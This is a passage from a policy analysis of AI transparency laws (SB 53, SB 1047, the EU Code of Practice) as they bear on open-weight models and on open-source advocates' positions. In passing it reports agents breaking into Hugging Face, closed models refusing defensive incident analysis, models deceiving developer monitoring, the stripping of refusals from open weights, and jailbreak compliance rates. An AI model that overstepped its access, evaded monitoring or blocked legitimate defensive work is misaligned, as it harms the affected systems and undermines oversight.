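The laws are weakest at making reports comparable, because they fix the subjects of a report but let the developer choose the tests. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a developer that allows one attempt per test will report a success rate of 10%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Both figures are true, but a reader comparing the two developers' cards could easily think that one model was far more dangerous. For incidents, METR has asked investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, according to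 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A legislature could require similar details about every test.

### Boilerplate and official-looking advertising

Some critics have the opposite worry, that lawyers will fill mandated reports with stock phrases that inform nobody. Anthropic's share filing gives this worry some support. Securities law has specified for decades what such filings must contain, and it carries serious penalties for false ones, yet Mowshowitz found mostly repetitive boilerplate, with some important passages. A developer's lawyers have good reason to write about biological weapons in the same style.

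Liability can make a document more sober as well as duller. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. The two statements may be compatible, since delaying one's own unsafe model is different from slowing the whole field. But an investor who heard only the promise might have expected more restraint than the filing offered.

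A legal duty to publish safety findings could also make them more persuasive as advertising. Quanta Magazine's comparison with drug commercials becomes more apt once the law requires the report. A developer can then say that it has met California's transparency requirements, and customers may assume that an official has checked the results, although SB 53 doesn't require such a check.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies rather than changes in the same firms' behaviour. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Several of the largest frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggested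 that these companies wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but had little reason to aim for a high one.

Those scores describe disclosure before SB 53 took effect. They give some reason to think that a legal minimum would have the most effect on companies that published very little, and might not increase disclosure by developers that already publish long system cards. The minimum could even give those developers an excuse to cut their reports down to what the law requires.

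Researchers could test the worry about boilerplate by measuring how much of each new report repeats the developer's previous one, how many unfavourable results it contains, and whether it describes the tests well enough for an outsider to repeat them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of system cards from before and after SB 53 on these measures.

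## Open and closed weights under the same duties

The state disclosure laws have no separate tier for open-weight developers. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying a model to include making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that posts a frontier model's weights for download therefore has the same duties as one of similar revenue that sells access to a chatbot. Those duties can still affect the two differently, because an open-weight developer cannot recall its model, sees little of how people use it and cannot stop anyone from modifying it.

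### Frameworks, reports, incidents and updates

The table compares the positions of an open-weight developer and a closed developer of the same size. The European column covers models with systemic risk, whose developers must reduce risks as well as describe them.

| Duty | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | About the same | Harder |
| Report before release | Same for the basic items, harder for risk summaries | Harder |
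| Incident reports | Easier | Harder |
| Updates after release | Easier | Harder |

Parts of a framework do not depend on how a developer releases its models. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must describe who has them. Filling these roles takes staff, but no more for a downloadable model than for a closed one.

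A closed developer can filter requests, suspend accounts and widen access gradually. A downloaded copy of an open model has only the safeguards trained into its weights, and users can remove them. Tom's Hardware describes "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop refusing dangerous requests. Many are available on Hugging Face.

SB 53 doesn't specify which safeguards are good enough, so an open-weight developer can comply by admitting in its safety framework that it will have no control over the model after release. Its security duties are also slightly lighter, because the framework only has to cover protecting unreleased weights. In Europe that admission would not be enough, because the developer must reduce the risk.

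The seven basic items in California's transparency report are equally easy to provide for open and closed models. The risk summaries that large developers must add are harder for open weights, because a test of the model with its safeguards in place is a poor guide to what people will do with it. OpenAI addressed this when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI *fine-tuned* gpt-oss, or trained it further on selected tasks, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. SB 53 does not explicitly require such a test. But its definition of catastrophic risk covers risk from deployment, which includes release for modification, so a risk assessment that ignored modification would be hard to defend.

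Incident reporting duties are lighter for developers that know less about how their models are used. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and an open-weight developer will discover fewer incidents because it has no logs of what people do with their own copies. Some reportable incidents can hardly happen to it. Nobody can steal weights that are free to download, and a copy running on a stranger's computer cannot deceive the original developer's monitoring, because the developer does not monitor it. The open-weight developer therefore files fewer reports, and the state learns less about its models.

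European rules require developers to track serious incidents as well as report them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Tracking is difficult without logs. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned how companies monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

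A closed developer may change its model many times a year, and each time it must decide whether the change is substantial enough to need a new transparency report under SB 53. An open-weight developer makes fewer releases, so it faces this decision less often. If it discovers a dangerous flaw, though, a corrected version helps only the people who download it. European developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but an open-weight developer cannot add new safeguards to copies already downloaded.

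### When somebody else modifies the model

Suppose a large laboratory trains a model with one trillion weights, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and releases the weights. A firm with ten employees fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of legal documents and sells the result as a legal assistant. The fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, and costs about $830 at the rental price assumed earlier.

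As the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California counts the laboratory's original computation towards the model, so the legal assistant is itself a frontier model. But that computation does not seem to count towards the firm that built the assistant, and the firm used only 0.0003% as much as the laboratory. On the natural reading, the firm has no duty to publish a transparency report or to report incidents.

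The laboratory doesn't have to publish a new report either, because the firm deployed the modified version. The laboratory must report critical safety incidents pertaining to "its frontier models", but SB 53 doesn't specify whether that includes a copy someone else has altered. Members of the public may also send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the firm could report voluntarily.

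Suppose the firm's fine-tuning removes the model's refusal to help with biological weapons, deliberately or by accident. Under SB 53, nobody is responsible for the missing safeguard itself, but the laboratory must keep the commitments in its framework. If it committed to testing how easily outsiders could remove the safeguard and skipped the test, it broke the law. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to a customer who used the assistant to plan an attack.

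The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a different rule for the EU. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. In this example, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $93 million. The ten-person firm uses far less than that, so the laboratory remains the provider and must report serious incidents.

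The one-third rule is only an indication, though. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a model's refusal to help with weapons could change the risk a great deal and cost only $830, so a strict regulator might treat the firm as a provider even though it used little computation. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

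The European Commission shifts responsibility for large modifications away from the original developer because the developer could not reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. This reasoning suggests that the developer should still deal with the removal of a model's refusals, which is easy to foresee because people have already done it to many open-weight models. The developer should probably include this in its risk assessment before releasing the weights.

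California and the EU differ more over large modifications. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and another uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it. The improved model is a frontier model under SB 53 because its training took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total. But neither company used more than 10^26 FLOP itself, so on the natural reading of SB 53 the model has no frontier developer. In the EU, the second company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, with the full duties, because it used 37.5% as much compute as the original training.

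SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. A version that the California State Assembly analysed treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 has no equivalent threshold, which makes it easier to build on open weights but leaves less information available about some heavily modified models.

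### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU treats open models below the systemic-risk threshold more leniently than closed ones. Developers of qualifying open models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing weights reveals little about copyright compliance or training data.

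To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission regards a licence as too restrictive if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the Llama models would not qualify whatever their size. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or collects personal data for anything except security.

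These conditions suit many Chinese developers better than American ones. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion weights have one of two very permissive licences, Apache 2.0 or MIT, compared with 29% of American ones. A permissive licence is only one of the conditions, but it is the one a company's lawyers can most easily get wrong.

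The exemption disappears when a model has systemic risk. An open-source developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP needs little more than the copyright policy and the training summary. If it uses about 22% more, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it loses the exemption and takes on all the duties for systemic risk as well.

A developer that trails the frontier can try to avoid these duties, however, by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones and so has no systemic risk. The Commission's standard moves as the most advanced models improve, so the developer of an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed model would have a better case than the leader. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards to make the case, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that there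 is none.

### Why Meta refused the Code

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, the day the Commission issued its guidelines, that it would not sign the Code of Practice (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also predicted that it would hold back frontier models in Europe. He made no argument specific to open weights in his statement.

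The Code asks a developer of a model with systemic risk to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. This is arguably harder for a company that releases its model's weights, because it gives up control of the model on the day of release. The issue was a practical one for Meta, which had reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold.

Other developers' choices weaken this explanation. Mistral, which is best known for open-weight models, signed, and so did OpenAI and Google, which release some. They evidently thought they could sign and still publish weights, at least for models of the size they had in mind.

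Signing also brought an advantage in the first year, when the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. By refusing, Meta still had all the legal duties but gave up the simplest way to prove that it met them. Its refusal is good evidence that it disliked the Code, but weak evidence that the Code is incompatible with open weights. According to a table by Epoch AI, by April 2026 Meta's leading model, Muse Spark, was available only through a service.

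### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have created a much clearer conflict. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely. No developer can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

Before passing the bill, the legislature narrowed the definition of a full shutdown to cover only models and modified versions that the developer controlled. This made the objection much weaker, because a developer would have had to be able to shut down copies on its own machines but not copies that others had downloaded.

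SB 53 has no shutdown duty, so critics who apply the old objection to it are mistaken. An open-weight developer can comply with all of SB 53 even after losing control of its model. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to a shutdown duty by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, as does the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall one. For an open-weight model, either order could stop new downloads from the developer's own site, but existing copies would keep running.

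### Irreversible release and marginal risk

The safety argument for treating open weights more strictly starts from this loss of control. A closed developer that learns criminals are using its model to hack hospitals can quickly block them, while an open-weight developer can do little. When a mistake can't be undone, it makes sense to require more care beforehand, and a duty to publish test results before or at release fits that reasoning fairly well.

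The usual reply is that irreversibility matters only if the release adds something. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which popularised the idea of *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to identify a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show how much risk open models add. They concluded that there was not yet enough research to do this for most kinds of misuse.

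A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. Criminals using existing tools carry out 200 successful attacks a year, and the number rises to 206 after a new open-weight model appears. The model's marginal risk is six attacks a year, even if criminals use it in all 206. If defenders also use the model and prevent ten attacks, the release does more good than harm.

One weakness of marginal risk as a guide to policy is that the baseline moves. If ten releases in a row each increase attacks by 3%, no single release looks alarming, but attacks rise from 200 to about 269. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what the previous one already made possible.

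SB 53 uses a version of marginal risk that partly avoids this problem. It excludes a model's output from catastrophic risk if the information is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the source, but not a rival's open-weight model. By contrast, the European Code's security rules exempt a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

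Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both sides. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss, even after they fine-tuned it as an attacker might, might slightly increase biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models but did not substantially advance what such models could do. This is direct evidence that one model posed low marginal risk, although OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in the result.

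Some of the best-documented incidents involved closed models. The hackers in Anthropic's espionage report used Claude, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models for help analysing the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own servers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the episode to argue that policy should not favour either kind of model, though it wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

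These cases don't prove that open weights are safer. Developers of closed models can detect and announce misuse, while misuse of downloaded models mostly leaves no record with the developer, so counting known incidents will make closed models look worse. The Hugging Face episode does show that open weights can help defenders, and a fair estimate of marginal risk has to include that benefit.

Hacking is the area where the marginal risk from open weights seems to be growing. The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier on tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, down from six to ten months in 2025. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. If the lag held, open-weight models would match its hacking ability between August and November. Organisations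 with early access to Mythos would have until then to repair their software, because nobody could recall the open weights once they were published.

The risk therefore depends on what a model adds to the tools already available when it is released. An open-weight model that is less capable than several similar ones adds little, whereas one that is better at hacking than any other model could add a great deal. This is a reason to require developers to publish a comparison with the best available tools. SB 53 does not require one, though a developer could include it in its risk summaries.

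### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the measure.

| Source | What it measured | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
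| Mozilla | Performance | 3% |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Capability | Just over 4 months |

The general estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap grew from about seven points to eight. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher than Kimi K2.6 in November 2025. The scores are uncertain, and the likely ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. The longer lags for hacking and furniture assembly come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

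The 3% comes from the first *State of Open Source AI* report by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open source. A percentage is hard to compare with a lag in months, because three points on a test might represent a month of progress or a year. Mozilla's later figure, as reported by Tom's Hardware, is close to Epoch AI's.

All of these estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the post, the data are imperfect, and private tests often run open models through outside services, which may make those models perform worse. A general gap of four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate.

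The best open models reached this level with relatively little computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and that models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai used between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24. All are below the European threshold for systemic risk, and the American threshold is at least 17 times as high as any of these figures. Epoch AI's table has no estimates for several newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, which may have used more. But if these figures are roughly right, the state laws have so far placed no duties on most leading open-weight models, so they cannot have held back the developers of those models.

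Open models are at a commercial disadvantage. Mozilla reports that they account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. In its survey of more than 950 developers, 79% used open models but only 51% had put them into working products, compared with 63% for closed models, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. At small companies the shares were almost equal, at 53% for open models and 54% for closed ones, but at large companies they were 57% and 73%. Developers who had given up on open models mostly blamed integration, maintenance and operational complexity.

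### Downloaded Chinese models

Many of the open-weight models that American rules might disadvantage are Chinese. Cumulative downloads of Chinese open models had passed those of American ones by August 2025, and the lead had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of weekly traffic by April 2026, the Manhattan Institute reports. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, since large companies can buy directly from OpenAI or Google.

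The Manhattan Institute wants more American open-weight models but does not blame disclosure laws for the shortage. It says Chinese models win mainly on price, and American laboratories release weights too irregularly for other companies to plan around them. It also says the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a better one. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Distillation also makes computation thresholds less reliable, because a distilled model can acquire abilities that took the original model's developer far more computation to produce.

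The state laws are hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no American assets. If that developer only releases weights, a state has nobody else to penalise, because Hugging Face does not become a frontier developer by hosting them, nor does an American company by running them.

Europe has gone further towards closing this gap. A developer that uploads a model to a public repository is normally its provider, wherever the developer is based, and some of the AI Office's requests for information in August went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. A foreign developer can avoid the provider's duties by clearly excluding the European market, but a European company that then builds the model into a product becomes the provider. Of the rules discussed here, this one could burden a small company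 most. For example, if a start-up in Lyon used such a model for a medical assistant, and the model had systemic risk, the start-up would have to evaluate and report on the model as though it had trained it.

If American open-weight developers comply with the state laws and foreign ones ignore them, each American developer would pay $5 million a year, using the deliberately high figure from earlier. That is about 4% of what one 10^26 FLOP training run costs, a small disadvantage compared with differences in price and licensing. An American developer might lose some customers by publishing an unflattering test result, but a hospital or bank might prefer a model with a safety report to one without.

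A rule that stopped American companies from releasing weights would do much more harm, because their users could switch at once to Chinese models, which have weaker safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If a tenth of such requests moved from the American models to DeepSeek's, the average compliance rate would rise from 8% to 16.6%. This calculation somewhat overstates the safety of American open weights, since a determined criminal can strip the refusals from any downloaded model. But the weaker safeguards still matter to ordinary businesses, because agents running on DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to fall for hijacking attempts than agents running on American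 models.

American closed developers could gain from restrictions on Chinese models. According to Tom's Hardware, Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Tom's Hardware also quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, who thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as "some commercial anxiety". A ban on running Chinese weights would remove some of their cheapest competitors, while a disclosure law leaves those competitors on the market. Proposals to restrict downloads therefore deserve closer scrutiny for entrenchment than the duty to publish a report.

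## How open-source advocates have responded

Nearly all open-source advocates want people to remain free to download model weights, but they disagree about whether developers should have to publish safety information. Some reject frontier safety rules, arguing that they protect closed laboratories. Others accept transparency duties for the largest developers but oppose licensing, restrictions on release, and liability for what other people do with a developer's model. Others mainly want the government to promote open models. Several organisations have argued for more than one of these positions.

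### Rules as protection for closed laboratories

The charge that safety rules are meant to remove open competitors predates all the disclosure laws. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote on X that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. If their warnings succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI. He considered this a catastrophe because he expected AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge and culture.

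Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made one of the best-known versions of the capture charge that month in an interview with the Australian Financial Review. He said that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He objected mainly to licensing, which Altman had proposed to the Senate in May, and called it a "colossally dumb" idea. But he also said that good regulation would include transparency requirements for technology companies.

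LeCun has extended the charge of regulatory capture beyond licensing. In November 2025, he told Senator Chris Murphy that Murphy was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture. California had already enacted SB 53, a disclosure law, and no American state had a licensing law.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has opposed the disclosure laws. In June 2025, Anjney Midha, then a partner there, called New York's RAISE Act a stupid bill that would hurt America while its adversaries raced ahead. After California's governor signed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the law had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but risked squeezing them out and entrenching the biggest companies, because it regulated how developers build AI.

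McCune praised provisions that exempt most start-ups from the duties he feared would squeeze them out, so his two judgements are hard to reconcile. His other objection, that SB 53 would encourage states to take the lead in place of Congress, has held up better, since New York and Illinois copied most of the law.

Andreessen Horowitz also supports some disclosure. Its roadmap for a federal law, published in December 2025, proposed that developers state basic facts about each model, such as who built it, its intended uses and the languages it supports. This is close to the seven-item report that SB 53 requires from small frontier developers. The firm's remaining objections to SB 53 therefore mostly concern the role of the states and the risk frameworks and summaries that only large developers have to publish.

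Smaller groups and commentators have repeated the charge. From the New World's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech* gives the view of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, which welcomed a congressional report partly because it saw open models as a protection against monopoly and regulatory capture. Bolt (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, argues that large AI companies are pushing for federal regulation to limit open-source AI. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for more than disclosure. The argument applies more strongly to their federal proposals than to SB 53, because a testing rule, unlike a duty to publish, could keep an open-weight model off the market.

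### Transparency without liability for strangers

Other open-source organisations have themselves argued for transparency. In July 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI (a non-profit research group that trains open models), GitHub and three other organisations published a joint paper on the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation. They asked for proportionate requirements for large models rather than a blanket exemption for open models. They also wanted lawmakers to make clear that posting a component in a public repository would not by itself make someone subject to the act.

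The final act's exemption for open models below the level of systemic risk gave open-source advocates part of what they wanted. Many other groups and governments also lobbied for lighter rules on open models, so the paper cannot be credited with the result.

In October 2023, LeCun and Ng both signed a broader statement on AI safety and openness organised by Mozilla. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power. People who rejected most frontier regulation could sign this alongside people who wanted strong transparency rules, so a signature doesn't show what someone thinks of disclosure requirements.

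Advocates can consistently accept disclosure and reject liability because the two costs grow differently. Suppose that 10,000 people modify an open-weight model, and that each modified version has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a $50 million claim against the original developer. The developer's expected cost is

10,000 × 0.00001 × $50 million = $5 million

and it doubles if twice as many people modify the model. The developer doesn't know who these people are and can't turn any of them away. A safety report costs the same however many people download the model. For a group such as EleutherAI, which publishes its training data and code along with the weights, much of what a transparency law might demand is already public, although tests for catastrophic risk may not be.

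None of these organisations appears to have campaigned against SB 53 the way open-source groups campaigned against its predecessor. This may be because they accept disclosure requirements, or only because they saw that the law did not cover them.

Some people outside the movement think that open-weight developers should have the same duties as other developers. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that ordinary use of open models poses foreseeable risks, and that a developer should have to reduce those risks whether or not it chooses to release the weights. It also argues that Congress should require risk assessments for both open and closed models. Mozilla's statement and the Tech Policy Press article are compatible on disclosure, but they differ on what should happen when a developer can't reduce a risk without keeping the weights private.

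### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, united these groups that year. At first the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models of similar ability, but a June amendment limited it to those that also cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm.

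Ng objected that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its harmful applications. He compared this to holding the maker of an electric motor responsible because somebody might build a bomb with it. LeCun predicted that developers would stop distributing open-source models if they were liable for bad uses of products built on them. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California made the same argument that August when they asked the governor to veto the bill.

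Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote jointly to Wiener about their concerns. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from more than a hundred young companies, which warned that developers could go to jail. Large companies, including Meta and Google, also opposed the bill, as did the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched in December 2023 to promote open AI.

Legislators changed the bill several times before passing it in August. The table compares the main objections with what the legislature did about them and with SB 53, enacted a year later.

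| Provision in SB 1047 | Objection | Change before passage | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Nobody can switch off downloaded copies | Limited to copies under the developer's control | No such duty |
| Responsibility for modified versions | Developers would answer for strangers' changes | Anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning could become the responsible developer | No general responsibility for strangers' changes |
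| Duty to prevent critical harm | Releasing weights might itself count as careless | "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" | No such duty, but developers must follow their own frameworks |
| New agency for frontier models | Officials could tighten the rules | Agency dropped, though a board remained | No such agency or board |
| Perjury for false statements to the state | Honest mistakes could bring prison | Removed | Civil penalties, for large developers only |

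The amendments resolved the objections about perjury and the new agency, and most of the objection about shutdown. They only partly resolved the objection about modified versions. Under the final bill, the original developer remained responsible if someone spent $9 million turning its model into a hacking tool. A developer considering an open release could reasonably have worried about this, since a court would have had to decide how much care was reasonable for a model that nobody could recall after release.

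Supporters of SB 1047 reasonably replied that Meta's largest Llama model that year used less than two-fifths of the threshold computation, so the bill would not have covered any open-weight model of that scale then on the market. Opponents were concerned about later models and argued that developers would decide years in advance whether an open release was worth the legal risk.

The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His veto message focused on a different complaint, that the bill considered a model's size and cost but not whether it was used in a high-risk setting. *Position* (2025), a paper on small open models, lists SB 1047 among the regulations defeated by criticism over innovation. The open-source campaign probably contributed to that criticism, but so did OpenAI, Google and investors, and nobody can isolate the campaign's effect.

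While SB 1047 was pending, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggested that resistance to it could be a turning point for AI regulation. He was right in one respect, since SB 53 contains none of the provisions that open-source groups fought hardest. Critics who still predict that SB 53 will end open source are using arguments about SB 1047. Open-source advocates still complain, as they did in 2024, that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all, and they fear that the next law will bring liability back. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which many open-source researchers liked.

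### Public support for open models

Advocates who want government help argue that American open models are too few and too irregular, whatever the safety laws require. Lambert is also in this group, and his ATOM Project calls for American laboratories that train open models and have at least 10,000 advanced chips. Repealing SB 53 would not supply the money or hardware he is requesting.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced by Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, would require less of the government. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would identify barriers to the use of American open models and work with companies, including start-ups, to remove them. It would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards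 and help with weapons, publish the results, and compare the models' cost and performance with those of American ones.

Under the bill, a *qualified open model* must come from an American developer, so Chinese models would be scrutinized but would get no support. Evans says the bill doesn't fund computation or exempt anyone from a safety law. It adds a different kind of disclosure, in which the government tests models and publishes the results. The Commerce Department could download and test a foreign developer's weights even if that developer has no American assets and can therefore ignore SB 53.

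PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* says the bill was introduced on 27 August 2026. A House subcommittee passed it five days later, on 1 September, but it still needed votes in the full committee and both chambers.

The Manhattan Institute proposes an antitrust *safe harbor* that would legally protect the leading laboratories when they cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. In return, each laboratory that used it would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an article in Just Security reports that company lawyers cannot confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories about security problems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have asked for government action on this problem for years.

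The Manhattan Institute admits that a suitable model would be hard to choose. The model would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and old or limited enough not to reveal the laboratory's trade secrets. The think tank believes that a narrow range of models meets these conditions.

As a response to entrenchment, the bargain would let the biggest laboratories cooperate in exchange for releasing older models. They could abuse that permission, for example by agreeing to delay a product in the name of safety. The required releases would give some of the benefit back to everyone else. They would help a start-up that builds on other people's models, but they could hurt one that trains its own open models, since OpenAI can afford to give away a model that a small laboratory hopes to charge for. Just Security's article also suggests a problem for start-ups with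 few lawyers, which may need the antitrust protection even more than OpenAI does and have fewer old models to offer in exchange.

*Position* goes further and proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their best closed models. Outside researchers could then study how such systems work without receiving the valuable weights. This would also be a disclosure requirement, but for a working model instead of a report. Outsiders could learn a good deal about training methods and perhaps about deceptive tendencies. The requirement would be less useful for the risks that SB 53 emphasises, because a small model may lack the large one's dangerous capabilities.

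### The open letter of July 2026

Around 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. A group of companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

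The signatories ask policymakers for four main things:

- wider access to computation for start-ups and researchers;
- investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
- no "premature restrictions on open models";
- separate treatment of ordinary distillation and unlawful copying.

The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights after release, and others can make modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories respond that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. They add that many researchers can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses, whereas a closed one may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

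The letter's signatories don't discuss any duty to publish or report, and they don't mention SB 53, RAISE, safety frameworks, system cards or incident reports. They use "transparency" to mean that outsiders can inspect the weights. The letter therefore doesn't show that they oppose disclosure laws. Their complaint about closed models even supports such laws, since published test results are one of the few ways for outsiders to learn how a closed model fails. But the signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which suggests some disagreement with SB 53, because it requires developers to assess dangers that have not yet caused any harm.

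Inspecting a model's weights replaces only some of what a disclosure law provides. A university with enough chips can repeat a developer's test of an open-weight model's hacking ability, which is better than reading about it. But the weights don't show what was in the training data, whether the developer skipped a test it had promised, or what happened when its staff used an early version.

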